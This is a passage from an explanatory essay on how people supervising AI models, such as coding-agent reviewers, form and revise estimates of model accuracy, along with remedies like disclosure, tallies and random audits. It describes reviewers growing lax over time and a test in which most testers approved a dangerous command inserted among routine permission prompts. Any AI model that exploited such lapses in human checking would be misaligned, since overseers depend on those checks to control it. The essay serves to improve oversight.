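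People in this experiment probably could not see the improvement. The Cognitive and Motor Performance Lab's *most people dont trust automation and it gets worse*, which appears to describe the same experiment, reports that trust kept dropping even after the aid became perfect, and that the researchers gave people no direct feedback on performance. The lab suggests that people learned early that the aid's advice was not worth considering, stopped checking it and so never noticed that it had improved.

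Without feedback, people could compare the aid's answers only with their own. When people are often wrong, even a large improvement in an aid only slightly changes how often they agree with it, and someone who has stopped checking would hardly notice. Rittenberg and colleagues also found that the aid's reliability influenced trust more when people's self-confidence increased. This makes sense if people were checking the aid's answers against their own.

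People's starting beliefs could explain why an aid that began at 70 percent did not lose their trust. Yu, Berkovsky and colleagues also found that systems seemed to gain trust if their accuracy was above about 70 percent and lose it if their accuracy was below that. If trust rises when an advisor does better than people expected, this threshold should be near their starting estimate. In the vessel experiments, people who had heard nothing about the aid's record initially estimated its accuracy at about 70 percent. If this explanation is right, the threshold would be higher for people who expect more of a system, as many now do of AI.

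Rittenberg and colleagues conclude that people should start using automation only once it is reliable enough. An overseer who gives up on a weak model may keep the same low opinion even after several better models have replaced it.

### How approval of coding agents changes with experience

Software developers who supervise coding agents now make this kind of judgment many times a day, and records of their work show that they approve a larger share of changes as they gain experience. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) covers 11,429 reviews from the first seven months of 2025, made by 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten code changes that AI agents proposed to public software projects. Reviewers approved 30 percent of changes in the earlier half of their reviews and 37 percent in the later half. When the researchers ordered all the reviews by reviewer experience,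 approval rose from 28 percent in the first tenth to 42 percent in the last.

Yu and colleagues think reviewers most likely got used to the agents and inspected their code less closely. In the same projects, approval of changes written by people fell from 38 percent in January to 29 percent in June, so reviewers had not become more lenient overall. Meanwhile, they wrote 22 percent fewer comments on each of the agents' changes, even though those changes did not get noticeably shorter.

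The fall in comments is inconclusive. Better code would also lead to more approvals and fewer comments, since a reviewer who finds nothing wrong with a change has little to say about it. And a reviewer who has correctly learned that an agent is usually right has good reason to spend less time checking its work. All four of the main agents received updates during 2025, and Yu and colleagues didn't measure whether the agents' code improved. They attribute the rise in approvals to each reviewer's experience rather than to the date, but reviewers gain experience as time passes, so the two are hard to separate.

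The change was also modest and uneven. About half of the reviewers became more approving and 28 percent became less so. *Beyond Lexical Metrics* (2026), which examines reviewers in the same data, suggests that the shift may be too small to show up in simple statistics on the wording of their comments. The typical reviewer had only 17 reviews, with eight or nine in each half, so an individual's approval rate would often change by twenty points just by chance. One therefore can't tell from these records which reviewers had really changed.

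People who use agents for their own work show a larger shift. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that newer users of its coding agent, Claude Code, let it run without approving each action in about 20 percent of sessions, while people who had used it for 750 sessions did so in over 40 percent. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in 9 percent of its turns, compared with 5 percent for people with about ten sessions. Anthropic interprets this as people moving from approving every step to watching and stepping in when something goes wrong.

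Some of the increase may have little to do with learning. People who dislike the agent are unlikely to reach 750 sessions, and newer users may not yet have changed the default setting, which required manual approval at the time. Users also had good reasons to approve more. Between August and December 2025, the agent's success rate on Anthropic staff's hardest tasks doubled, while their interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session.

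Whether users learn an agent's true accuracy depends on which outcomes they see. During a session, they can see whether the code runs, whether it passes its tests and whether the agent is obviously stuck. They may not see whether the code still works three months later, or they may not connect a later failure with the agent. Researchers also have trouble observing later outcomes. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analyzed about 400,000 sessions and counted a success as verified if there was hard evidence such as passing tests or saved work. By this standard, people in software jobs succeeded in about 30 percent of sessions. Anthropic could not measure whether anyone later used the code.

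More outcomes will not help if they measure the wrong thing. Suppose 98 percent of an agent's changes pass their tests, but only 90 percent still work after three months. Someone who watches a thousand test results will know the pass rate to within about a point. She will be very sure of her estimate of the agent's accuracy, but it will be eight points too high.

Permission prompts give even less feedback. Coding agents use them to ask before running a command, and nearly every command is harmless. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97 percent of these prompts, although they reject 39 percent of the plans the agent proposes. In a test with 1,053 paid software testers, researchers replaced one prompt in each session with a request to run a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6 percent of the testers refused it. They refused about 17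 percent of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5 percent after fifty or more prompts.

Anthropic published these figures to support replacing the prompts with an automated check, which blocked 89 percent of the same commands. The testers also had nothing of their own to lose in the artificial environment, so they may have been less careful than usual. Still, we would expect a decline within a session if people learn from outcomes. After fifty harmless prompts, a person can reasonably believe that the next one is very probably harmless too. But the danger rate could still be as high as about 6 percent, and even a much lower rate could justify taking a few seconds to read a command that might delete a database.

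## What do people take an error on one task to say about other tasks?

So far the engineer has been estimating how often the model is right overall. But a model's accuracy depends on the kind of task. Suppose it gets 98 percent of changes to invoice layouts right and 80 percent of changes to tax rules. If 90 percent of its changes are to layouts, it is right about 96 percent of the time overall. If the company starts asking for equal numbers of both, its overall accuracy falls to 89 percent, although the model is the same.

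Before the engineer can learn from an outcome, she has to decide which other repairs it is evidence about. If she sorts repairs into narrow groups, she has little evidence on each. Suppose she has twenty outcomes, five for each of four kinds of repair, and the model is correct about 90 percent of the time. An average of all twenty will typically be off by about seven percentage points, and an average of five by about thirteen. She should therefore pool the outcomes unless the model's accuracy on the kind of repair she cares about differs from its overall accuracy by more than about twelve points.

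Differences that large are plausible. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes current systems as "jagged" because they excel on difficult benchmarks but fail at some basic tasks. In *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, Gans (2026) points out that users need to know whether an AI will answer their particular question correctly, but usually see only coarse signals of its overall quality. His model treats an AI's knowledge as a set of points, with the AI interpolating across the gaps between them. A random question is more likely to fall in a wide gap than a narrow one. If half the gaps are one unit wide and half are three, the average gap is two units wide, but the average question falls in a gap of 2.5. Users therefore run into more errors than the average gap suggests, and finding out where the AI works can be slow.

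### Judging AI by what people find hard

In *Human Learning about AI*, Dreyfuss and Raux (2024) argue that people use what they know about other people to fill gaps in what they know about an AI. People expect tasks that are hard for humans to be hard for the AI too, which the researchers call *human projection*.

This is a good way to reason about people. Suppose a student is equally likely to be strong or weak at mathematics. Strong students correctly answer 98 percent of easy questions and 70 percent of hard ones, while weak students correctly answer 80 percent of easy questions and 20 percent of hard ones. The table shows what someone who reasoned perfectly would conclude about the student from a single answer.

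| Answer seen | Chance that the student is strong | Expected accuracy on hard questions |
|---|---|---|
| None yet | 50% | 45% |
| Easy question right | 55% | 48% |
| Hard question right | 78% | 59% |
| Hard question wrong | 27% | 34% |
| Easy question wrong | 9% | 25% |

Failing an easy question is the worst sign about a student's ability, because strong students almost never do it. The same reasoning works for an AI only if strong AI systems also rarely fail easy questions.

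Dreyfuss and Raux found a case where questions that were harder for people were not harder for an AI system. They took 414 multiple-choice questions from an international school mathematics test and measured each one's difficulty by the share of adults who got it wrong. The August 2023 version of ChatGPT 3.5 answered 82 percent correctly, compared with 67 percent for the average person. It missed about a fifth of the questions at every level of difficulty.

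When 911 participants estimated ChatGPT's chance of getting various questions right, their estimates ranged from about 90 percent for the easiest to 65 percent for the hardest. Another 222 participants made the same estimates for a randomly chosen person, and theirs ranged from 85 percent to 30 percent. So people expected ChatGPT to do better than a person but to struggle with the same questions. They overestimated its accuracy on easy questions and underestimated it on hard ones.

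The researchers then tested how people learn from one outcome. Participants estimated the chance that ChatGPT had answered a hard question correctly, found out whether it had got a different question right, and estimated again. Based on the fitted effect of difficulty, a failure on an easy question lowered their estimates by about five points more than a failure on a hard one, and a success on a hard question raised them by about thirteen points more than a success on an easy one. Someone who knew that a question's difficulty for humans was irrelevant to ChatGPT's performance would have changed their estimate by the same amount whether the question was easy or hard.

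The effect of difficulty may have been smaller after failures because people also generalize between similar questions. The question they were predicting was always hard. Failing an easy question suggested low ability, but that question was less similar to the one they were predicting, which would have weakened the failure's effect. If this explanation is right, failing an easy question would lower people's estimates more for other easy questions than for hard ones.

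### Practice, and a chatbot for parents

A second experiment by Dreyfuss and Raux tested whether people overcome the habit with practice. Over 60 rounds, 117 participants gave each math problem to either an AI or a randomly chosen person, then learned whether their choice had solved it. The AI solved 66 percent of both grade-school and high-school problems, while people solved 78 percent of the grade-school problems and 23 percent of the high-school ones. The best strategy was therefore to give the grade-school problems to people and the high-school problems to the AI.

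In theory, someone who fully projects human difficulty onto the AI can never settle on that plan. When she sees the AI beat people at hard problems, she concludes that it has more ability and must beat them at easy ones too, so she ends up using it for everything or for nothing.

To vary how much people projected, the researchers gave the AI a name, Morgan, and a human-like manner for half of the participants, and presented it to the others as a "black box". At the end, 34 percent of the Morgan group chose the AI for both kinds of problem, compared with 15 percent of the black-box group. In the Morgan group, 55 percent chose the best plan, compared with 73 percent of the black-box group.

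Some of these mistakes were probably bad luck. If someone split the thirty easy problems evenly between the AI and people, the AI had about a 30 percent chance of doing at least as well as the people. Luck doesn't explain the effect of the presentation, but the evidence for that effect is mixed. In an earlier sample of 309 people, the black-box presentation also reduced the share who used the AI for everything, but did not make the best plan more common. Dreyfuss and Raux think many people in that sample had misjudged which problems were harder.

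Their third experiment used Dewey, a chatbot that answers parents' questions by finding the closest match in a library of answers that humans have checked. When it makes a mistake, it gives a good answer to the wrong question. The researchers showed 905 current or expecting parents five real exchanges, three with useful answers followed by two with useless ones. Half of the parents saw useless answers that reflected misunderstandings a reasonable person might make, and the other half saw strange ones. If a parent asked which brand of car seat to buy, for example, a reasonable misunderstanding would be to explain where to install one, and a strange answer would be to discuss brands of baby food.

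Other parents had rated the strange and the reasonable answers as equally useless, but the strange ones reduced people's estimates of Dewey's accuracy by 80 percent more. When participants could choose between a link to the chatbot and a link to parenting articles, 39 percent of those who had seen strange mistakes chose the chatbot, compared with 49 percent of the others. Over the next three weeks, about six people who had seen strange mistakes used it, compared with about fifteen of the others.

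Dewey's answers are mostly very useful, so people who gave up on it because of a strange mistake lost a good source of advice. Still, they could not know how it chose its answers, and a strange match could well have been a sign of a bad matching system. The experiment did not compare Dewey with worse chatbots to see whether they make stranger mistakes.

### Easy failures in older and newer tools

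Researchers saw a similar reaction to automation long before language models. In "Automation Failures on Tasks Easily Performed by Operators Undermine Trust in Automated Aids" (2006), Madhavan, Wiegmann and Lacson had people look for targets with an automated aid. In the first experiment, the aid missed targets either only on easy trials or only on difficult ones. In the second, its errors were misses or false alarms, and it made them either only on difficult trials or on both easy and difficult ones.

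In both experiments, people who had seen the aid fail on easy trials trusted it less and disagreed with it more on difficult ones. They also became more willing to report targets themselves and performed worse overall. In the first experiment, they were wrong to trust the aid less on difficult trials, because it missed no targets there, and those were the trials where people most needed help.

Some of the extra harm from errors on easy tasks may come from people noticing them more. In *How Accurate Does It Feel?* (2023), Papenmeier, Kern and colleagues had 225 people judge made-up classifiers that sorted sentences by whether the writer wanted a laptop or a jacket. Three of the classifiers were right 73 percent of the time. One made its mistakes on sentences that were easy to sort, another on difficult ones, and the third on sentences that could have been about either product. People thought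 the first was the least accurate and the third the most accurate. Mistakes on sentences with no clear answer are hard to recognize, so people could misjudge a classifier just by counting the errors they see, without generalizing from them. Noticing cannot explain the results of the mathematics experiment, because Dreyfuss and Raux told people whether each answer was right.

A newer test found no clear effect on what people would pay. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) showed 577 people ten attempts by an AI tool to draw diagrams. The tool failed one, three or five times, either on the simplest diagrams or on the most complex. Participants then bid to use the tool on new diagrams, earning 50 cents for each success. Someone who thinks the tool has a 50 percent chance of success should bid about 25 cents.

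The average bid was 27 cents after one error and 21 cents after five, which implies a drop of about twelve percentage points in the expected chance of success. The average was 23 cents after errors on simple diagrams and 25 cents after errors on complex ones, a gap small enough to be due to chance. But the margin of error is wide enough to include a penalty of about five points, similar to the one after a failure in the mathematics experiment.

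The average bid could also miss what people had learned, because the new diagrams ranged from simple to complex. Someone who had learned that the tool failed on simple diagrams should bid less for those and more for the others, which could leave her average unchanged. Other measures did show some effect. Ratings of how useful AI is fell slightly more after easy errors, and in an exploratory analysis, people who rarely read or watch anything about AI bid less after five easy errors than after five hard ones.

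Anthis and colleagues suggest that people may not mind an unusual pattern of errors as long as they can recognize it. Their tool's errors were all at one end of the difficulty scale, so the pattern was easy to spot. They propose repeating the experiment with errors that are harder to predict.

### How a more capable model can do worse

People also have to decide whether two tasks are related. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan studied this in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (2024) by collecting 18,972 examples of people generalizing from one answer to another. Each participant estimated how likely an unnamed language model was to answer a question correctly, saw how a model had answered a different question, and could then revise the estimate. The questions came from 79 sets of test tasks, covering subjects from law to logic puzzles.

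With randomly paired questions, most people did not change their estimate. The researchers therefore trained a small language model to predict which pairs would change people's minds, and showed participants more of those pairs over seven rounds. The model predicted that people would revise their estimate for 46 percent of random pairs if the first answer was wrong and 32 percent if it was right. For example, a wrong answer to a chemistry question was likely to affect expectations about a metabolism question, but a right answer about a television comedy was unlikely to affect expectations about arithmetic.

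This way of generalizing can make a more capable model perform worse in use. Vafa and colleagues imagine one model that can do only arithmetic, and another that can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but not the simpler single-variable kind. Users soon learn to give the first model only arithmetic, and it is always right. When they see the second model solve multivariable problems, they assume it can do all mathematics. If they give it equal numbers of all three kinds of question, it is wrong a third of the time.

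The second model still answers twice as many questions correctly as the first. It is the worse choice only if a wrong answer does more harm than a right answer does good. The argument therefore applies mainly to high-stakes work, where people should use a model only if they are very sure of it.

Vafa and colleagues tested this with eight real models, using their trained predictor to stand in for people's beliefs. They scored each model by how well these beliefs matched its actual answers. GPT-4 scored highest when right and wrong answers mattered equally, but lowest when the score was set for someone who would use a model only if at least 99 percent sure it would answer correctly.

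The evidence for this reversal is thin. In the strictest setting, the eight scores ranged only from 0.379 to 0.392 and came from 500 sampled pairs of questions, so the order could be partly chance. The strict score depends almost entirely on how much confidence people had in answers that turned out to be wrong, and that confidence averaged roughly 60 percent for every model. Someone who needed to be 99 percent sure would not have used a model at that level of confidence. People also formed these beliefs after seeing a single answer, whereas regular users see many. The calculus example shows that a better model can do worse, but these scores don't establish that GPT-4 did.

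### An overseer who can check only the easy cases

The engineer can often tell whether an easy repair works by reading it, but she cannot check the hard ones. Suppose the model gets 90 percent of easy repairs and 99 percent of hard ones right, while she gets 95 percent of the easy ones and 70 percent of the hard ones right. She should then write the easy repairs herself and leave the hard ones to the model.

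With enough outcomes, she will learn that the model gets 90 percent of easy repairs right. Her estimate for hard repairs depends on how she thinks accuracy on the two kinds is related. She might assume that the model is equally accurate on both, or that its accuracy drops by 25 percentage points on hard repairs, as hers does. Or she might count a hundred easy outcomes as only ten hard ones and combine them with a starting estimate of 70 percent that has a prior strength of 10. The table shows her estimates for this model and for one whose accuracies on easy and hard repairs are reversed.

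| | Model that is better at hard repairs | Model that is better at easy repairs |
|---|---|---|
| True accuracy on easy repairs | 90% | 99% |
| True accuracy on hard repairs | 99% | 90% |
| Her estimate for hard repairs if she assumes equal accuracy | 90% | 99% |
| Her estimate if she assumes a drop of 25 points | 65% | 74% |
| Her estimate if a hundred easy outcomes count as ten hard ones | 80% | 85% |

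If she assumes equal accuracy, she expects the first model to fail on ten hard repairs in a hundred, when it will fail on one. She still rates it above herself and lets it do the work. If she assumes that it struggles where she does, she estimates its accuracy at 65 percent, below her own 70. She then writes the hard repairs herself and makes thirty mistakes in a hundred, when the model would have made one.

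If she assumes the second model is as accurate on hard repairs as on easier ones, she overrates it by nine points. She expects one failure in a hundred hard repairs and gets ten, all in work she cannot check. If she instead assumed the model was less accurate on hard repairs, she would at least be careful, although her estimate would be sixteen points too low.

All three methods wrongly rank the second model above the first on hard repairs. Checking more easy repairs would only make her surer of how the models do on easy ones. Comparing the models' answers with her own on hard repairs would help very little, because she would need more than a thousand such comparisons to tell the two models apart.

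People seem to judge AI on unfamiliar work by how it does on familiar work. Pareek, Velloso and Goncalves (2024), in *Trust Development and Repair in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, studied people working with an AI whose expertise complemented their own. According to the summary in *Mind the Gap!* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2025), people based their trust in the AI for unfamiliar items on how well it did on familiar ones. The same review describes an experiment by Erlei and colleagues in which an AI made a systematic error in one of two unrelated prediction tasks. People then delegated less to it in the other task as well, although its predictions there were the best possible.

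*Mind the Gap!* reports a more realistic case, in which bilingual writers used a language model to help produce one charity advertisement in English and one in Spanish. Those who started with the Spanish assistant, which the researchers expected to be weaker, used the English one less afterwards. This had no measurable effect on how much money the advertisements raised. As in the experiment with the scripted assistant, some carryover is sensible when the same system does both jobs, though Biswas and colleagues consider it an error to let experience in one language affect use in another.

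### When it is reasonable to generalize by difficulty

Dreyfuss and Raux do not claim that human projection is irrational. Most users know very little about how an AI works or what its developers trained it on, and human performance is at least a familiar starting point. Someone who ignored how hard tasks are for people and learned about each kind of task separately would avoid the distortion, but would need many more outcomes and might put off using a helpful tool. Which approach is better depends on how closely the AI's failures match what people find difficult. They did not match at all in the mathematics experiment, but that experiment covered only one model from 2023 and one kind of test.

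This defense works best for a person's first guesses. Once she has seen dozens of outcomes on hard problems, she has direct evidence and less reason to rely on an analogy with people. An overseer who can check only easy cases never gets that evidence, so she relies on her assumption about difficulty just as much however long she works with the model.

Judging an AI by analogy with people can also mislead users about things other than task difficulty. *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025) reports a laboratory experiment in which people predicted the choices GPT-4o would make on behalf of a human user. On average, their predictions were much closer to the choices people made than to GPT-4o's.

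Grouping tasks by how similar they look may not solve the problem either. The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence* observes that in humans, skill at one thing often predicts skill at similar things, while AI tools can solve one problem and fail at another much like it. Vafa and colleagues give an example from Llama-2, an older language model, which correctly worked out a soccer player's position after a series of swaps but got a nearly identical question wrong. An overseer who kept a separate record for puzzles of this kind would have put both questions in the same group.

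## What helps people estimate a strong model's accuracy?

A remedy can improve people's estimates of a model's accuracy, their reliance on it, or their final decisions. Improving one doesn't necessarily improve the others, and few experiments have measured all three.

### Outcomes and explanations

The obvious first step is to show people outcomes. Jones and colleagues found that when people didn't see outcomes, a model's track record made no clear difference to how persuasive it was. They suggest that much everyday use of AI may happen without this feedback.

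Many developers have hoped that explaining a model's answers would help people estimate its accuracy without outcome feedback. *Impact of Model Interpretability and Outcome Feedback on Trust in AI* (Ahn, Almaatouq and colleagues, 2024, first circulated in 2021) compared explanations with outcome feedback in two experiments with 1,511 people. Participants estimated how likely couples from real speed-dating events were to want a second date, then revised their estimates after seeing an AI's. Some also saw a chart of the facts that most influenced the AI's estimates, either in general or for that couple. Some learned after each case whether the couple had matched. The AI was right about 79 percent of the time and usually did better than the participants, so most of them could improve their estimates by moving them closer to the AI's.

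Seeing outcomes raised the weight people gave the model's advice by about 0.3 standard deviations in both experiments. Explanations raised it by 0.09 to 0.15, and most of those differences could have been due to chance. The effects on final estimates were smaller. Seeing outcomes reduced people's errors by 0.16 standard deviations in one experiment and by 0.05 in the other, where the difference was not statistically clear. Explanations did not clearly reduce errors in either experiment.

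Seeing outcomes may have improved accuracy only slightly in part because it made people's reactions more extreme. People who saw outcomes moved past the AI's estimate in 21 percent of cases and away from it in 7 percent, compared with 8 and 3 percent without outcomes. Ahn and colleagues attribute the small gain to both habits. In their analysis, though, errors kept falling until people had moved about twice the distance to the AI's estimate, so mild overshooting probably did little harm. Moving away from the AI is a more likely cause. People tended to do this after following the AI on one case and finding that their first answer had been better.

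Seeing outcomes raised reliance here but mostly lowered it in the experiments by Jones and colleagues, probably because people started with different expectations. Accurate information should raise reliance among people who underrate a model and lower it among people who overrate it, so a remedy can correct people's estimates and still make them use the model less.

### Stated and experienced accuracy

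An overseer could read the model's test results instead of waiting for outcomes. *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models* (Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach, 2019) examined how people combine a stated accuracy with their own experience. In the first of three experiments, 1,994 people predicted whether speed daters wanted to see their date again. Some read that the model had been right on 60, 70, 90 or 95 percent of a large set of earlier cases, and others read nothing about its accuracy. The model gave everyone the same answers. After twenty cases, a screen showed participants their own accuracy and the model's, which was 80 percent.

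Before that screen, people switched to the model's answer more often if they had read that its accuracy was high. Stated accuracy accounted for about 6 percent of the variation in switching before the screen and 1.4 percent after it. In a second experiment, people who had seen the model get all twenty cases right still switched more often when its stated accuracy was 90 percent rather than 60 percent. The stated accuracy made no clear difference after people had seen the model get only eleven right.

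Someone who has read that a model is right 90 percent of the time is sensible to ignore that figure after seeing the model get only eleven of twenty cases right. A model with 90 percent accuracy would do that badly less than once in ten thousand attempts, so the earlier test probably didn't apply to these cases. But the same model would get sixteen or fewer right about 13 percent of the time, so someone who had read 90 percent and saw 80 should have changed her estimate only slightly, as long as she thought the earlier cases were similar to the new ones.

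In the first experiment, people in every group agreed with the model more often after the screen showed them its accuracy, even if they had read that it was 90 or 95 percent accurate and then saw 80. The screen also showed people their own accuracy, and only 3.4 percent had matched the model. Among the 146 people who had read that the model was 60 percent accurate and had themselves scored between 60 and 80 percent, the rate of switching to the model's answer rose by 11 to 15 percentage points. People seem to have compared their own score with the model's, and Yin and colleagues suggest having people try a task alone first so that they can make this comparison.

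These experiments measured reliance and trust ratings. Rechkemmer and Yin (2022), in *When Confidence Meets Accuracy*, also asked 1,224 people after each case how likely the model's answer was to be right. The model's stated accuracy was 60 or 90 percent, its confidence scores were low or high, and it got 55 or 95 percent of the first twenty cases right. People saw its accuracy on those twenty cases only after finishing them, and then beside every later answer. The table shows how much, in standard deviations, each difference changed people's responses on the last twenty cases.

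| Difference between groups | Belief that answers were right | Switching to the model's answer | Trust rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced accuracy, 95% or 55% | 0.45 | 0.75 | 0.77 |
| Stated accuracy, 90% or 60% | 0.27 | 0.19 | 0.10 |
| Confidence scores, high or low | 0.56 | No clear effect | No clear effect |

Experienced accuracy had the largest effect on people's behavior, partly because its two levels were further apart. Confidence scores changed people's stated beliefs but not their behavior. People may simply have anchored on the scores, which used the same 0-to-1 scale as the question about belief.

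Before people had seen any results, a stated accuracy of 90 rather than 60 percent raised their belief in the weaker model's answers by only 2.7 percentage points. They could also go by a confidence score shown for each answer.

The study's four measures did not include the accuracy of people's final answers. On the last twenty cases, every group saw the same answers from the model, and 80 percent of them were correct. People's own first answers were correct 63 percent of the time. Those who had seen the low figure switched to the model's answer less often, so they probably missed some correct answers. Rechkemmer and Yin warn that people may put too much faith in a record of only twenty cases.

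### When disclosure changes decisions

Bhattacharya, Dugar and colleagues (2024), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly*, measured final decisions. They gave 545 people transcripts from a 1950s television show in which three contestants claimed to be the same person and two were lying. In each of five transcripts, participants picked the contestant they thought was honest, then saw the AI's picks and could switch to them. The AI was right on one, two or three of the five, and half of the participants knew how many.

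The weakest AI was right only one time in five. People who did not know this followed it often enough to become less accurate than they had been alone, while people who knew relied on it less and did not lose accuracy. With the AI that was right three times in five, people became more accurate whether or not they knew its record, and both groups relied on it about equally.

The researchers also asked people how many of the AI's picks they thought were correct. People had expected too much of the weaker AIs, but the best one roughly matched their expectations, so they learned little about it from the disclosure. The experiment therefore supports using disclosure to protect people from a bad advisor, but it doesn't test whether disclosure helps people who underrate a good one. Also, an AI that is right 60 percent of the time is strong only compared with people who did slightly better than chance.

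The choice of figure matters too. *Not all information is equal* (Du, Huang and Yang, 2019) describes an experiment in which 60 participants used a joystick to keep a swarm of drones on course while searching the drones' photos for people. The two tasks were on separate screens, and participants could see only one at a time. An automated detector sounded an alert when it classified a photo as containing a person. In each block of 50 trials, 15 contained a person. The weaker of two detectors sounded an alert on 13 of those 15 and stayed silent on 24 of the other 35.

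That record yields three kinds of accuracy figure. The detector was right on 37 of 50 trials, or 74 percent. It caught 87 percent of the people and correctly stayed silent on 69 percent of the empty scenes. Of its 24 alerts, 13 were real (54 percent), and of its 26 silences, 24 were correct (92 percent). Those last two figures are the ones someone needs when deciding whether to trust a particular alert or silence. Each participant received one of the three kinds. The table shows how often they trusted a silence without checking the photographs, and their average score per trial on both tasks together.

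| Figures that people received | Trusted silence, weaker detector | Trusted silence, stronger detector | Score, weaker detector | Score, stronger detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all trials it got right | 47% | 80% | 10.6 | 12.2 |
| Share of alerts and of silences that were right | 84% | 91% | 11.0 | 12.2 |
| Share of people and of empty scenes it judged correctly | 38% | 60% | 9.9 | 11.4 |

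People who knew how often a silence was correct came closest to relying on silences as much as they should have. The last group needed to know how common the targets were to work this out, but nobody had told them, and they scored worst. Neither trust ratings nor accuracy at finding people clearly differed between the groups. The better scores came from the steering task, because people who checked fewer photographs had more time for it. Du, Huang and Yang also asked people how reliable they thought the detector was but did not report the answers. Everyone was given a figure, so the experiment compares kinds of disclosure but does not test disclosure against none.

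Earlier automation studies fit this pattern. According to Du and colleagues, Walliser and colleagues (2016) found that people used a target-recognition system better and performed better when they knew how often its identifications were correct. Bagheri and Jamieson (2004) told people what share of faults an automated monitor would catch, and found no sign that this helped, compared with an earlier study in which people were not told.

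### Keeping a tally

A running count of right and wrong answers should help anyone who learns at a fixed rate, because they gradually forget old outcomes and give recent ones too much weight. Suppose an engineer has seen a model get 90 of 100 repairs right, and it then makes a mistake. If she learns at a rate of 0.2, she moves her estimate a fifth of the way toward each new outcome, so an estimate of 90 percent falls to 72. The tally falls only to 89. After a hundred outcomes, the tally is typically off by about three percentage points by chance, while her own estimate would keep varying by about ten.

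The closest thing to a direct test is an experiment by Dzindolet, Pierce and colleagues (2002), which Du and colleagues summarize. People searched 200 photographs of terrain for a camouflaged soldier, with help from a human or an automated aid. Afterwards, half of them learned how many errors the aid had made. Those who learned the count rated both human and automated aids more favorably than the others did, which suggests that people relying on memory overestimated how many errors the aid had made. But they saw the count only once, at the end, so the experiment doesn't show whether a running count on the screen would keep people from overreacting to each new error.

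Showing people an AI's past performance may also lead them to rely on it more even when it is wrong. *Engaging with AI* (2025), which compares ways of presenting AI advice for high-stakes decisions, suggests that such a display probably had this effect. Confidence scores worked better, because people followed the AI more when it was right and less when it was wrong. A tally can't do this because it gives the same figure for every answer. Someone who learns from a tally that a model is better than she thought will accept more of its right answers and more of its wrong ones. She still gains if the model is more accurate than she is.

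None of the experiments above cleanly tests the effect of a running count. Such a test would show two groups the same few hundred outcomes, one by one, give only one group the count, and then compare the groups' accuracy estimates, reliance on the AI and final answers.

A tally would need some care even if it worked as hoped. It would show 100 percent after three successes in three attempts, so it should start with some imagined outcomes, as the updating formula does. When the company installs a new model, the engineer should restart the tally or give old outcomes less weight. A tally also can't correct for missing outcomes, so it would not help the doctor who sees results only from her biopsies.

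### The effect of correcting a system's errors

Overseers often have to fix a model's errors as well as notice them, and this may lower their opinion of it. In *Soliciting Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback for Interactive Machine Learning Reduces User Trust*, Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan (2020) had 153 people review 90 photographs in which a simulated AI had drawn boxes around human faces. The AI made 18 errors. Everyone marked the AI's work on each photograph as right or wrong, but one group also deleted wrong boxes and drew missing ones, and believed the AI would learn from these corrections.

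People who made corrections estimated the AI's accuracy lower and gave it lower trust ratings, whether the AI got better, got worse or stayed the same over the session. The researchers suspect that correcting an error makes it easier to remember, since people spend longer on it than on a right answer. The engineer also spends longer on errors. If she needs a minute to accept a good repair and an hour to rewrite a bad one, a hundred repairs from a model that is right 95 percent of the time will take her 395 minutes, including 300 on the five mistakes.

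In July 2026 the same team tried to separate the effect of making corrections from the effect of believing that the AI was learning. *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust* (Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan, 2026) reports three experiments. The first used the face-detection task again, with 107 people. Believing that the AI was learning made no clear difference. People who made corrections again judged the AI less accurate, but the difference fell just short of statistical significance, and trust ratings did not clearly differ. Those who made corrections were also more inclined to think that the AI had got worse. The evidence is weaker than the paper's abstract suggests, and it isn't fully independent of the 2020 experiment, which supplied half of the groups.

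The other two experiments, with 144 and 94 people, used an AI that sorted textbook passages into history and computer science. It listed the five words that had influenced it most, and some participants replaced these with words they thought more relevant. This had no clear effect on perceived accuracy or trust. In both experiments, people thought the AI became more accurate as they went on, although its accuracy stayed at about 80 percent.

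The researchers think the difference arose because choosing relevant words is partly a matter of opinion, so people felt they were teaching the AI their own way of thinking rather than fixing its mistakes. That is plausible, but the tasks also differed in other ways, and each passage did have a correct subject. Participants in all of these experiments only reviewed the AI's output, so the results don't show whether making corrections changes how much people rely on a system or how well they decide.

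### Checking a random sample

The engineer could avoid many of these problems by choosing some repairs at random and finding out for certain whether each one works. She needs to choose them before anyone has seen the model's answers, for example by having a computer draw ten numbers from each week's hundred. She then has to test all of them on a copy of the billing system, including those she would have thrown away. She should keep these results apart from the outcomes that reach her in other ways, because customers' complaints are not a fair sample.

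Suppose a full test takes an hour. The table shows what she would learn if 95 percent of the tested repairs worked. The range is the 95 percent confidence interval for the model's true accuracy.

| Repairs tested | Repairs that worked | Range for true accuracy | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 19 | 76–99% | 20 hours |
| 100 | 95 | 89–98% | 100 hours |
| 200 | 190 | 91–97% | 200 hours |
| 400 | 380 | 92–97% | 400 hours |

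A hundred tests would be reasonable. If she knows she is right about 85 percent of the time, she can see that the whole range for the model's accuracy is above her own, and doubling the number of tests would narrow the range only a little.

She should do the tests early. If she tests ten repairs a week, she finishes after ten weeks. The company replaces the model after about seventeen weeks, so she has seven weeks, or 700 repairs, in which to use the result. By following the model instead of her own judgment, she would make about 70 fewer mistakes, with nearly an hour and a half of testing for each one avoided. If she tests twenty a week, she finishes after five weeks, and the same hundred hours of testing prevent about 120 mistakes, at fifty minutes each.

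If she doesn't know her own accuracy, she also has to write and test her own repair for each case on the list before looking at the model's. By the earlier calculation, about 130 such cases would usually be enough to tell whether she or the model is more accurate.

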